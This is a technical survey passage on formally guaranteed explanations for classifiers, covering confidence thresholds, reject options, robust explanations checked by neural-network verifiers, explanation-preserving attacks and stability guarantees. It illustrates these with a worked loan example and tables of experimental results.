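Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, extend sufficient reasons to the worst-case score. They define the minimum confidence threshold of an explanation as the score closest to the decision boundary among all inputs that match it. For {1, 3} in the loan model, this threshold is 0.5. A confidence-aware explanation is a minimal subset whose minimum confidence threshold is at least as good as a value τ that the user chooses. An ordinary sufficient reason corresponds to τ = 0.

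One example applies this to boosted trees, which add up the numbers returned by many decision trees. Its two trees separate the iris species *setosa* from other irises, and a negative score means *setosa*. For one flower, the explanation is a petal width of 1.9. The first tree then returns −3 or −1, depending on petal length, and the second always returns −2. The total is −5 or −3, so the minimum confidence threshold is −3, which corresponds to a confidence of 95% in *setosa*. This flower scores −3, so its explanation preserves the whole margin.

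For larger models, a solver has to find the worst total. Chagas and colleagues turn each path through each tree into a rule, as for random forests, but each rule gives a number instead of a vote. They then use the solver to minimize or maximize the sum of these numbers with the explanation's features fixed.

*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) calls an input that attains this score a "worst instance". It also covers "tree-specific" explanations, which consider each tree's worst case separately. This approach is faster but can be too pessimistic. For example, one tree may return its lowest value only if feature 2 is present and another only if it is absent, so no applicant can get both of those values.

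The deletion algorithm still works with a confidence requirement. Fixing another feature rules out some matching inputs and adds none, so the lowest score cannot fall. The expected score can fall, however. For the applicant without feature 3, adding feature 3 to the fixed set {1} lowers the expected score from 2.0 to 1.0 and raises the expected squared change from 6 to 9.

A stronger guarantee sometimes requires different features rather than more. Replacing {1, 3} with {1, 2} raises the guaranteed confidence from 62% to 82% without adding a feature. Extending {1, 3} to reach the same guarantee would take at least three features. Chagas and colleagues therefore recompute the explanation from scratch. In one example from the Adult income data, the model was 98% confident, but its five-feature explanation guaranteed only 51%. A six-feature explanation guaranteed 89% and kept only three of the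 original five.

The method was tested on boosted trees for four datasets, with 100 inputs from each class and τ set to 25%, 50% or 75% of each input's own score. The table gives averages for the positive class, with the guaranteed confidence first and the number of features second.

| Data (features) | Model's confidence | Ordinary explanation | τ at 25% | τ at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (10) | 84% | 59%, 3.5 | 70%, 4.0 | 81%, 5.3 |
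| Adult (14) | 87% | 58%, 4.9 | 71%, 5.1 | 84%, 6.7 |
| Mushroom (22) | 99% | 62%, 3.3 | 91%, 4.7 | 99%, 8.0 |
| Spambase (57) | 92% | 52%, 13.3 | 71%, 15.2 | 89%, 19.1 |

Ordinary explanations lost most of the margin. On Spambase, the model's average confidence was 92%, but the explanations guaranteed only slightly more than 50%. Results for the negative class were similar, except on Mushroom, where ordinary explanations guaranteed 83%.

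Chagas and colleagues describe the added length as modest, but they measure it as a share of all the features in the dataset. On Spambase, the strictest setting adds about six features, which is 10% of the 57 available but makes the explanation 44% longer. On Mushroom, the explanation more than doubles. The 25% setting looks like a better trade-off. On Adult, it adds only 0.2 features on average and raises the guaranteed confidence from 58% to 71%.

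A separate test found an explanation with the same number of features but a better guarantee for between 1% and 34% of inputs, depending on the dataset and class. A program that returns the first minimal subset it finds may therefore give the user a weaker guarantee than it could with the same number of features.

### Linear models that can abstain

Some classifiers have a reject option, meaning that they decline to decide when the score is too close to the threshold. Suppose the lender approves applicants who score at least 3, refuses those who score −3 or less, and sends everyone else to a loan officer. An explanation of an approval must now guarantee a score of at least 3, so neither {1, 2} nor {1, 3} is enough.

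Fernandes and Rocha find a minimum explanation for such approvals with a greedy method, adapted from an algorithm for linear classifiers without a reject option in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020). The method starts with no features fixed and every feature at its worst value, which gives the loan applicant with all five features a score of −5.5. Fixing features 1 to 5 at their actual values raises this worst-case score by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 respectively. The method fixes the features with the largest gains first until the score reaches 3. The score is 1.5 after features 1 and 2 and 3.5 after feature 3, so the explanation is {1, 2, 3}.

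No shorter explanation exists, because the two largest gains add up to 7 and the applicant needs 8.5. The deletion algorithm does not guarantee the shortest explanation. If it tries the features in the order 1 to 5, it frees feature 3 and ends with {1, 2, 4, 5}, which is minimal but has one more feature than necessary. The greedy method is also fast, because its slowest step is sorting the gains.

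A feature that counts against the decision has a gain of zero, because its actual value is already the worst one. The applicant without feature 3 has gains of 4, 3, 0, 1 and 1. Her score is 3.5, so the lender approves her too, but her explanation must include all four features she has.

Rejected cases are harder because the explanation must keep the score between two limits. For example, an applicant who has only features 1 and 3 scores 0.5, so her application goes to the loan officer. Having feature 1 keeps her score from falling below −1.5, and lacking feature 2 keeps it from exceeding 2.5. These two facts are enough to explain why the model did not decide.

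A yes/no feature helps meet only one limit, so a program could treat the two limits separately. A numerical feature with a middling value can help meet both, which makes the best combination harder to find. Fernandes and Rocha use an integer program to choose the fewest features that meet both limits. This problem is NP-hard in general.

They compared their program with Anchors and with AbLinRO, an earlier method from *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024). AbLinRO solves a linear program for each feature. It guarantees a minimal subset, meaning that no feature can be dropped from it without losing the guarantee on the decision, but not necessarily the smallest possible one. The models were logistic regressions trained on ten datasets. The table shows the average number of features per explanation.

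| Data (features) | Decided: new method | Decided: AbLinRO | Decided: Anchors | Rejected: new method | Rejected: AbLinRO | Rejected: Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote (4) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Vertebral column (6) | 4.3 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Pima diabetes (8) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Heart disease (13) | 7.2 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
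| Credit card (29) | 15.8 | 20.3 | 0.2 | 17.3 | 20.4 | 7.6 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Covertype (54) | 20.1 | 22.6 | 4.5 | 43.6 | 44.5 | 5.4 |
| Spambase (57) | 28.2 | 30.2 | 1.2 | 44.0 | 48.9 | 2.2 |
| Sonar (60) | 42.3 | 52.4 | 2.7 | 39.3 | 48.8 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 (784) | 253.2 | 361.3 | 0.2 | 533.0 | 573.3 | 0.0 |

The new method usually gave shorter explanations than AbLinRO, by 30% for MNIST digits that were not rejected. Its explanations were longer for rejected heart disease cases, which should be impossible because a minimum explanation cannot be longer than another valid one. The two programs may not have applied exactly the same conditions.

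The width of the rejection zone affects how long the explanations are. For the Pima data, the model rejected only scores between −0.01 and 0.07, and all eight features were needed to guarantee a score in such a narrow range.

Anchors gave much shorter explanations on most datasets, but they carry no guarantee, and some were empty. On the credit card data, one class is so common that an empty rule often meets the 95% requirement. On MNIST, Fernandes and Rocha attribute the empty explanations to sampling, which often fails to find a useful rule among so many pixels. They did not measure how often the shorter explanations failed, so the table shows how much longer the guaranteed explanations are, but not how much more reliable. Among these ten datasets, AbLinRO's explanations were shorter than those from Anchors only for the decided breast cancer cases, although Rocha Filho and colleagues had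 reported that AbLinRO's were shorter.

The differences in speed were larger. The new method took between 1 and 23 milliseconds for a decided case and between 1 and 167 milliseconds for a rejected one. AbLinRO took between 0.2 and 68 seconds and was at least 100 times slower than the new method on every dataset. Anchors took between 0.06 seconds and five minutes. Although the integer program is hard in theory, solving it once was faster than solving one linear program per feature.

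### When a score is a confidence

The best measure depends on what the user wants to know. The lowest score is useful if the lender might become stricter. If the lender raised its threshold by 1, features 1 and 3 would no longer guarantee approval, but features 1 and 2 still would. The expected score and the squared change describe typical applicants better but, unlike the lowest score, depend on the chosen distribution. The lowest score, however, may come from a combination of feature values that no real applicant has.

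The sigmoid function always returns a number between 0 and 1, but that number is a trustworthy confidence only if the model is calibrated. This means that about 82% of the cases predicted with 82% confidence belong to the predicted class. Chagas and colleagues selected accurate models but did not test their calibration, and an accurate model can still be far too confident.

The loan model shows how arbitrary confidence percentages can be. If the lender multiplied every weight and the 5.5 by 10, no decision, sufficient reason or SDP would change. But the lowest score for features 1 and 3 would rise from 0.5 to 5, and the guaranteed confidence from 62% to 99.3%. The explanation would still guarantee one eleventh of the applicant's score. A requirement such as "at least 25% of the original score" is therefore safer than a fixed percentage of confidence when nobody has checked the calibration.

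A reject option does not need calibrated confidences. Fernandes and Rocha choose the limits of the rejection zone by counting errors and rejections in the training data. Their results suggest that scores near zero can be even less reliable than the sigmoid function implies. On the banknote data, the model rejected the 59% of test cases that scored between −0.35 and 0.01. Its accuracy was 95% on the remaining cases but 61% when it had to decide every case. It was therefore right about only 38% of the rejected cases, although the sigmoid function would have given those decisions a confidence of 50% to 59%.

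## Whether the decision withstands small changes outside the subset

A sufficient reason must hold whatever happens to the free features, even if they turn the input into something quite different. A robust explanation meets a weaker condition. It fixes the features in S and guarantees the decision only while the input stays within a stated distance ε of the original. In symbols, S is a robust explanation if

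f(z) = f(x) for every input z with z_S = x_S and distance(z, x) ≤ ε.

In the loan model, a simple way to measure distance is to count the features that change. If the applicant with all five features loses any one of them, she still scores at least 1.5 and the lender approves her, so S can be empty. If she loses two, the lender refuses her only when she loses features 1 and 2, which leaves her with −1.5, or features 1 and 3, which leaves her with −0.5. Fixing feature 1 prevents both refusals, and so does fixing features 2 and 3 together.

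| Features that may change | Minimal contrastive sets | Minimal robust explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One | None | The empty set |
| Two | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} |
| Three or more | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 5} | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 5} |

With three changes, the limit no longer makes any difference, and the robust explanations are the ordinary sufficient reasons.

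### Robust inputs get short explanations

Raising ε only adds inputs that could reverse the decision, so the smallest robust explanation stays the same size or grows. For the same reason, a decision that is hard to reverse has a small explanation. The applicant who lacks only feature 3 has a score of 3.5, and losing feature 1 alone lowers it to −0.5. With one change allowed, her explanation is {1}, and the explanation for the applicant with all five features is empty.

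Neural networks can show the same pattern. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* compares two small networks that recognize traffic signs. Explanations for the 20-neuron network needed 352 features on average when each pixel value could change by up to ε = 0.05. Explanations for the 100-neuron network needed only 287 on average, although ε was twice as large.

An empty robust explanation guarantees that no change within ε reverses the decision. This is the strongest possible result, though a user could easily mistake it for a failure of the method. The guarantee is specific to the input, whereas an empty rule from Anchors may mean only that one class is very common. An empty explanation doesn't show which features matter most, and finding out requires raising ε until the decision can change.

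### Adversarial examples and contrastive sets

An adversarial example is an input within ε of the original that gets a different decision. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows that the features changed in an adversarial example form a contrastive set, and that every contrastive set within ε corresponds to an adversarial example. It also shows that the duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive sets still holds with a distance limit, so a minimal robust explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive set within ε.

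With two changes in the loan model, the contrastive sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Feature 1 belongs to both, so {1} is an explanation. An explanation without feature 1 must include feature 2 for the first set and feature 3 for the second, which gives {2, 3}. The duality also holds in reverse, since {1, 2} and {1, 3} are the only minimal sets that share a feature with both {1} and {2, 3}.

A program built to attack a classifier can also help explain it, because the subset S must include at least one of the features changed in each adversarial example the program finds.

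Contrastive sets for images can be very large when ε is small, because a slight change to a few pixels rarely changes the decision. Izza and Marques-Silva searched for minimal contrastive sets in networks trained on MNIST. The sets averaged 186 of the 784 pixels for one network at ε = 0.08 and 572 for a convolutional network at ε = 0.15. A set of 572 pixels is a valid answer to "why not?", but few people could learn much from it. For the convolutional network, the search took about 16 minutes per image with 30 processors, and a simpler search on a single processor never finished within four hours.

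### The subset alone may be fragile

A robust explanation concerns changes outside S, so it does not cover the reduced input, in which only S remains. The loan applicant with all five features can lose any one of them and still be approved. Features 1 and 3 guarantee her approval, but if they are all she has, her score is 0.5 and losing either one reverses the decision. Her score falls to −1.5 without feature 3 and to −3.5 without feature 1.

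This happens with every minimal sufficient reason for her approval, because the reduced input is the worst case and removing any feature from a minimal subset makes it insufficient. The reduced input is robust to the loss of any one feature only if the explanation contains four of the five features, either {1, 2, 3, 4} or {1, 2, 3, 5}.

When all features outside the explanation are deleted, the reduced input may keep its class but change it after a tiny perturbation. The original input may still be very robust, because the deleted features could have supplied most of the margin. The original's robustness is also no evidence that the named features alone would be enough to withstand an attack.

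### Asking a verifier

For neural networks, researchers check robust explanations with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region changes the decision. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of its closest rival. If the bound is positive, no input in the region changes the decision. Otherwise, the verifier looks for a counterexample and splits the problem in two according to whether one neuron is on or off. The number of pieces can double with every split, so most verifiers have a time limit and can stop without an answer.

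VeriX, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, used such a verifier with the deletion algorithm on images. Its 2024 successor, VeriX+, saved time by checking features in batches and splitting a batch in half when the check failed. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, these methods could guarantee minimal explanations only for networks with about 20 to 60 neurons.

Here too, the result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. With two changes allowed in the loan model, trying features 1 to 5 in order gives {2, 3}, while trying them in reverse gives {1}. Starting with the features that matter least is therefore usually better, but a program has to estimate which ones those are before it has an explanation.

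FaVeX, the algorithm in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, makes this estimate by letting each feature vary alone and computing how small the gap to the closest competing class could become. On traffic signs, explanations for the 100-neuron network needed 287 features with this order and 852 with the original VeriX order. The VeriX+ order had already achieved most of this reduction, needing 290 features.

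FaVeX also reuses work between checks, because each check usually adds only one feature to those that may vary. It keeps the subproblems the verifier created in the last check, and it starts the next search for a counterexample from the closest previous attempt, varying only the new feature. It stops testing features in batches once single features start to fail. On the same network, these changes cut the average time from 477 seconds with batch search to 30 seconds, without making the explanations longer.

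### When the verifier runs out of time

If the verifier cannot determine whether a feature may vary, the safe choice is to keep it in S. The explanation remains valid but can include many features not shown to be necessary. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* reports an extreme case in larger networks with a limit of 60 seconds per check. The verifier found no counterexamples, so every feature in these explanations was kept because a check had timed out.

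The paper proposes "verifier-optimal explanations". When a check times out, the algorithm lists the feature as unknown but lets it keep varying in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The final explanation consists of the unknown features and those for which the verifier found a counterexample. Fixing all of them still guarantees the decision.

The table compares the two approaches on networks of about 25,000 and 230,000 neurons. The number in brackets is how many of the features had a counterexample.

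| Network and data | ε | Standard explanation | Verifier-optimal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 neurons, MNIST | 0.25 | 248 (0), 45 min | 255 (160), 10 min |
| 25,000 neurons, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 (0), 150 min | 462 (210), 19 min |
| 230,000 neurons, MNIST | 0.25 | 452 (0), 239 min | 457 (207), 74 min |
| 230,000 neurons, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 (0), 425 min | 733 (467), 109 min |

The gain in speed is large, although the results for the bigger network come from only three images per dataset. The explanations are no shorter. On MNIST, explanations for the bigger network still needed more than half of the pixels.

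The paper treats features with counterexamples as the more important ones, but its worked example gives a reason for caution. In a small network with nine features, the verifier times out on feature 7. The standard method fixes feature 7 and can then free feature 8. The new method leaves feature 7 free, finds a counterexample when feature 8 varies as well, and lists feature 8 as important. The counterexample proves that the decision can change when all these features vary together, but not that feature 8 is needed once feature 7 is fixed.

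### Smaller networks and looser bounds

Another way to save time is to check a simpler network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave similarly and replace exact outputs with ranges wide enough to cover the resulting error. Any subset that fixes the merged network's decision also fixes the original's. The reverse is not true, so when a check fails, the algorithm tries the counterexample on the original network. If the original network's decision does not change, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and checks again.

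In one example, a network with three inputs gives class 2 a score of 46 and class 1 a score of 15. With inputs 2 and 3 fixed, merging the three hidden neurons into one gives a range of 31 to 59 for class 2 and 12 to 28 for class 1. These ranges don't overlap, so the merged network is enough to prove that fixing inputs 2 and 3 preserves the decision. With only input 3 fixed, the ranges are 17 to 59 and 4 to 28, which overlap. Separating one neuron from the other two narrows the ranges to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which proves that input 3 alone is sufficient.

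The method reaches the same explanation as the deletion algorithm in less time. The average time fell from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 31 to 20 minutes on CIFAR-10, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on traffic signs. If the search stops early, untested features remain in the explanation, so the faster method gives a smaller one. After 100 seconds on MNIST, explanations averaged 204 pixels with merging and 409 without.

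Bassan and colleagues also tested subsets from methods that rely on sampling. On MNIST, 25% of the subsets from Anchors and 22% of the sufficient input subsets were robust explanations, and on CIFAR-10 the figures were 3% and 0%. In the earlier test, subsets from both methods preserved about 98% of MNIST decisions under small changes. The results may differ because the earlier test used different networks and relied on an attack, which can miss counterexamples.

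*FAME* avoids the need for a feature order by freeing many features at once. Features that can each be freed alone may not be safe to free together. The loan applicant, for example, can lose feature 1 or feature 2 and still be approved, but not both. *FAME* therefore computes the most each feature could move the score towards another class, and frees features only while the sum of these amounts stays within the margin.

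The loan applicant's margin is 5.5. With any number of changes allowed, features 1 to 5 can reduce it by at most 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 respectively. Features 5, 4 and 3 have the smallest effects and can be freed first, since together they reduce the margin by at most 4. Freeing feature 2 as well would raise that total to 7, which exceeds the margin, so the explanation is {1, 2}. In a neural network, the possible reductions are calculated from linear bounds on the scores, and each rival class has a separate limit. The bounds are tighter when fewer features can vary, so *FAME* starts with small groups and recalculates the reductions after each round.

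The table gives average explanation sizes and times for inputs whose decisions are not already robust. FC means a fully connected network, and CNN means a convolutional one. The last column gives the results after a final pass with VeriX+ to remove features that the approximate bounds could not free.

| Network | VeriX+ | *FAME* | *FAME*, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 280, 13.9 s | 225, 8.8 s | 224, 13.7 s |
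| MNIST, CNN | 160, 56.7 s | 122, 5.6 s | 114, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, FC | 313, 56.2 s | 333, 5.3 s | 333, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, CNN | 338, 185.0 s | 322, 7.4 s | 322, 138.1 s |

*FAME* was faster on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. Its explanations for the fully connected traffic-sign network were about 6% larger, although the paper describes its reductions in size as consistent. Approximate bounds can give smaller explanations than the exact verifier in VeriX+ because VeriX+ guarantees an explanation from which no feature can be removed, but not the smallest possible one.

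### Additive models

Neural additive models are easier to explain because each feature has its own small network. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* first estimates how much changing each feature by at most ε could lower the total score. These estimates only need to be precise enough to rank the features. The smallest explanation consists of the features with the largest possible drops, as in the greedy method for linear models, and a binary search finds how many are necessary.

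The table compares this method with the deletion algorithm, which tried the features either in a fixed order or starting with those the model was least sensitive to.

| Data | Additive method | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
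| HELOC home loans | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The explanations are short enough to read, unlike most image explanations. However, the new method was the slowest of the three on the home loan data. On the credit data, the deletion algorithm already produced explanations close to the smallest possible size when it was given a good feature order.

The paper also replaced each verifier check with 1,000 evenly spaced test values. This took five to seven seconds and gave even shorter explanations of about three features. But a verifier could confirm only 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on the home loan data. Even with one feature per network, sampling can miss a narrow dip in the score that reverses the decision.

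### Guarantees against one chosen class

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign, which is worse for a car to mistake for a 60 km/h sign than for a "no passing" sign. But a robust explanation has to rule out every other class, however serious the error, so the closest class can determine how long the explanation is.

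The program ViTaX lets the user choose the class to rule out. It ranks the features by how strongly a small change in each would affect the score of that class. A binary search then finds how many features, counted from the top of the ranking, can vary by ε together without the chosen class's score reaching the original class's score, while all other features stay fixed. For 784 pixels, this takes about ten checks instead of hundreds.

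ViTaX therefore reports the features that may change, whereas S contains the ones that must not. This makes its results easy to misread. On MNIST, ViTaX reported 121 pixels on average and VeriX reported 472, and the ViTaX paper treats the shorter list as better. But VeriX's list contains the pixels that must stay fixed, and ViTaX fixes about 663 of the 784 pixels. The ViTaX paper also calls the reported set minimal, although the algorithm searches for the longest safe list, and a longer list means a stronger guarantee for a given ranking.

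A short list can still be useful because it shows that changing a few sensitive features might be enough to produce the dangerous error, but it should not be read as a sufficient subset. When Wang and colleagues kept the reported pixels fixed and replaced the rest with pixels from images of the chosen class, the network avoided that class 97% of the time on MNIST but only 70% of the time on traffic signs.

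ViTaX was also much faster than VeriX, taking 12 seconds instead of 700 on MNIST and 47 seconds instead of 1,536 on traffic signs. With a different verifier, ViTaX took about a minute per image for a network with 693,802 parameters. For that network, raising ε from about 0.10 to 0.22 cut the number of pixels that could safely vary from 421 to 91.

### Attacks that leave the explanation unchanged

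People sometimes use explanations to spot tampering. If someone has altered a few words to change a classifier's decision, the explanation might highlight those words. An explanation-preserving attack tries to prevent this by changing the decision while leaving the reported features looking the same.

Robust explanations offer some protection against attackers. If an attacker changes the decision without moving the input further than ε, at least one feature in S must have changed, because changing the free features alone cannot change the decision. But the user may not notice, since a heat map shows where the important pixels are, and a slight change in their values can be invisible. There is no such protection against changes larger than ε. For example, with one change allowed in the loan model, an applicant with all five features and an applicant with none both get an empty explanation,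 although the lender approves the first and refuses the second.

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, offer a guarantee for a different kind of explanation, a ranking of features by importance. It applies to classifiers that make many predictions, each from a random group of features, and take a majority vote. With d features in total, the importance of feature i is

(1/d) × Pr(a group votes for the decision | the group contains i).

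Suppose the lender bases each vote on three of the applicant's five features and counts the other two as absent. The lender votes for approval with eight of the ten possible groups of three, including all six that contain feature 1, which gives feature 1 an importance of 0.20. Features 2 and 3 each get about 0.17, and features 4 and 5 each get about 0.13. The values add up to 0.8, the share of votes for approval.

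Tampering is hard to hide in such a vote. Groups that contain none of the altered features vote exactly as they did before, so any new votes for the attacker's preferred class must come from groups that contain at least one. The altered features therefore score higher in importance for the new decision. Wang and Jia use this kind of scoring to guarantee that the top-ranked features reveal an attack if the attacker changed only a few features. The ranking takes almost no extra time because the classifier has already computed the votes. The guarantee does not cover ordinary classifiers or feature subsets, and the user still has to recognize that a top-ranked word was altered.

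### The choice of distance

A robust explanation means little unless the reader knows both ε and the distance measure. Izza and Marques-Silva use a classifier with three numerical features that returns 1 if x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. The input is (1, 1, 1). Suppose ε is 1.5. If the distance is the sum of all the changes, feature 1 is a sufficient explanation, because x₂ + x₃ cannot exceed 3.5 while x₁ stays at 1. If the distance is the largest single change, x₂ and x₃ can both rise to 2.5 and reverse the decision, so the explanation needs feature 1 and one of the other two. Without any distance limit, it needs all three.

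Changes to images are usually measured by the largest change to any one feature, but this measure doesn't suit the yes/no features of the loan model. Any ε below 1 would allow no changes, and an ε of 1 would allow every feature to change at once. With features such as age and income, the result also depends on the units, since someone has to decide how many years count as much as a thousand dollars.

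The choice of ε is rarely obvious either. The MNIST experiments above used values from 0.05 to 0.25, so explanation sizes from different papers are not directly comparable. A developer can shorten explanations by choosing a smaller ε, which weakens the guarantee without making the model easier to understand.

The guarantee covers only inputs within ε changes of the original, however carefully someone chooses ε. With two changes allowed, feature 1 explains the loan applicant's approval. The guarantee then covers 11 of the 16 possible applicants who have feature 1. The lender approves all 11 but refuses three of the other five.

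## Whether the decision holds as more features are shown

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, used LIME to explain why a Vision Transformer recognized a loggerhead sea turtle in a photograph. A Vision Transformer divides an image into a grid of patches. The model still classified the image as "loggerhead sea turtle" when only the patches LIME selected were visible, but changed its classification to "coral reef" when three more patches were shown.

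A robust explanation starts from the full input and allows small changes to the free features. The turtle test instead hides all the free features, usually by setting them to 0, and then restores some of them to their true values.

A classifier can change its decision when more features are shown, even if it gave that decision a high probability on the subset. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example in which a Vision Transformer assigned "goldfish" a probability of 96% when shown only the quarter of the image that SHAP ranked highest. With one more patch, a 64th of the image, it assigned 55% to "axolotl" and 30% to "goldfish".

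### When true information should change the answer

The researchers argue on the DebugML blog that the predicted class should not change when more features are added to a good explanation. If the chosen features are evidence for a class, showing more of the same image should strengthen the case for that class. When a slightly larger subset leads to another class, the explanation may be plausible, but a user cannot rely on it to predict what the model will do.

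The argument assumes that the rest of the input does not count against the decision. Suppose the lender adds a sixth feature, a missed payment, with a weight of −2. An applicant with all six features has a total of 9 and a score of 3.5, so the lender approves her. Features 1 and 3 alone score 0.5, which is also an approval. Showing the missed payment as well lowers the score to −1.5, which is a refusal. The model is not at fault, because a missed payment is a reason to refuse.

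The explanation is still incomplete. The lender approves the full application because the applicant's other features outweigh the missed payment, but features 1 and 3 alone do not outweigh it. Features 1, 2 and 3 do, since they score 3.5 alone and 1.5 with the missed payment. An unstable subset may therefore correctly show evidence for a decision but not how much of it the decision needed. The turtle photograph may be a similar case if the three added patches showed coral. The model may instead have reacted to the unnatural pattern of visible and hidden patches, which would be a problem with the imputation rule.

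### Hard stability and the stability rate

Let S′ be any subset that contains S and at most r other features. The number r is the radius. S is hard-stable at radius r if

f(S′) = f(S) for every such S′,

where f(S) is the decision when only the features in S are visible. The stability rate is the share of these subsets S′ for which the decision is the same. S itself counts as one of them.

Starting from features 1 and 3, radius 1 gives five subsets. The score is 0.5 with nothing added, 3.5 with feature 2 added, 1.5 with either feature 4 or feature 5, and −1.5 with feature 6. Four of the five subsets keep the approval, so the stability rate is 0.8 and hard stability fails. The table compares this pair with features 1 and 2.

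| Radius | Subsets | {1, 3} keeps approval | {1, 2} keeps approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 (80%) | 4 (80%) |
| 2 | 11 | 8 (73%) | 10 (91%) |
| 3 | 15 | 12 (80%) | 14 (93%) |
| 4 | 16 | 13 (81%) | 15 (94%) |

Neither pair is hard-stable even at radius 1, but {1, 2} is the better choice by stability rate. The rate can rise with the radius, as it does for {1, 3} after radius 2, because most of the larger additions include feature 2. Once hard stability fails at one radius, it fails at every larger one, since a larger radius only adds subsets to check.

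At the largest radius, every combination of visible and hidden features is equally likely. For this applicant, who has all six features, the stability rate is then the same-decision probability (SDP) when each free feature is independently present or absent with equal probability. A subset that is hard-stable at the largest radius is also a sufficient reason for her approval. This doesn't carry over to images, because the test gives each free patch only two states, its true content or a blank, while a sufficient reason must hold for any content.

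Researchers also use "stability" to mean consistency across repeated runs of an explanation method. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) runs a method repeatedly, estimates the distribution of each feature's importance scores, and measures how much the distributions of different features overlap. Less overlap means a more reliable ranking. A method could return a different subset on each run even if every subset were hard-stable.

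### Guarantees from a smoothed classifier

Checking hard stability directly is rarely possible. If a subset contains 49 of an image's 196 patches, there are about 530,000 larger subsets to check at radius 3 and about a quadrillion at radius 10.

Xue and colleagues avoid this search by changing the classifier. Their smoothed classifier makes copies of the input and randomly hides features in them, leaving each feature visible with probability λ. It then runs the original classifier on every copy and averages the class probabilities.

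This limits how much a new feature can matter. If someone adds one feature to S, the result can change only in the copies where that feature stays visible, which are a share λ of the total. A probability cannot change by more than 1 in any copy, so the average for each class changes by at most λ. Adding r features changes it by at most rλ. Mathematicians call a function with such a limit Lipschitz. In the worst case, the leading class loses rλ and the runner-up gains rλ, so S is hard-stable at radius r if

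r ≤ (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ,

where p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes when only S is visible. The gap between them plays the role of the margin. With λ = 1/8 and probabilities of 0.85 and 0.10, for example, the guarantee covers any three added features.

The gap cannot exceed 1, so the radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ). The maximum radius is four features at λ = 1/8, two at λ = 1/4 and one at λ = 1/2. When λ is above 1/2, the radius is less than one feature, so the method guarantees nothing. Any useful guarantee therefore requires hiding at least half of the visible features on average.

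If the masks were independent, computing the average exactly would take 2ⁿ copies for n features. The proof doesn't require independence, so Xue and colleagues use 64 related masks that still leave each feature visible in the right share of copies. Each prediction takes 64 runs of the original classifier.

Smoothing can ruin a classifier that needs most of its input. In the loan model, approval requires either feature 1 or both features 2 and 3. At λ = 1/4, the model would approve at most 1/4 + 1/16, or about 31%, of the masked copies of any application. The smoothed model's decisions would therefore be very stable, but only because it would refuse every application.

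Images and sentences contain more redundancy, but the loss of accuracy is still large. An early draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* gives these accuracies for photographs and for tweets that express one of four emotions.

| Model | No smoothing | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, photographs | 89.3% | 80.9% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, tweets | 83.4% | 72.7% | 39.8% |

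Xue and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, which may be because they first trained their models on partly masked inputs. The loss was still pronounced for ResNet50, a convolutional network.

The guarantees were also modest. Xue and colleagues explained 2,000 photographs using the top 25% of patches by SHAP score, with λ set to 1/8. According to DebugML, about 20% of the explanations gave the same class as the full image and had a guaranteed radius of at least 1% of the image. Each patch was 1.6% of the image, so fewer explanations may have had a guarantee covering a whole patch.

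The true radii are probably much larger than the formula guarantees. When Xue and colleagues searched 250 photographs for additions that changed the prediction, the radii they measured often covered up to half of the image, though such a search can miss counterexamples. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't help explain the original one.

### Estimating the rate by sampling

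Jin and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged. They draw N of the larger subsets at random, run the classifier on each, and count how often the prediction matches the one for S.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of samples needed. The probability that the estimate differs from the true stability rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

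N ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε².

For an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.1, and the formula gives 3.00/0.02, or about 150 samples. As with estimates of the SDP, this number does not depend on how many features the input has. It does not depend on the radius either.

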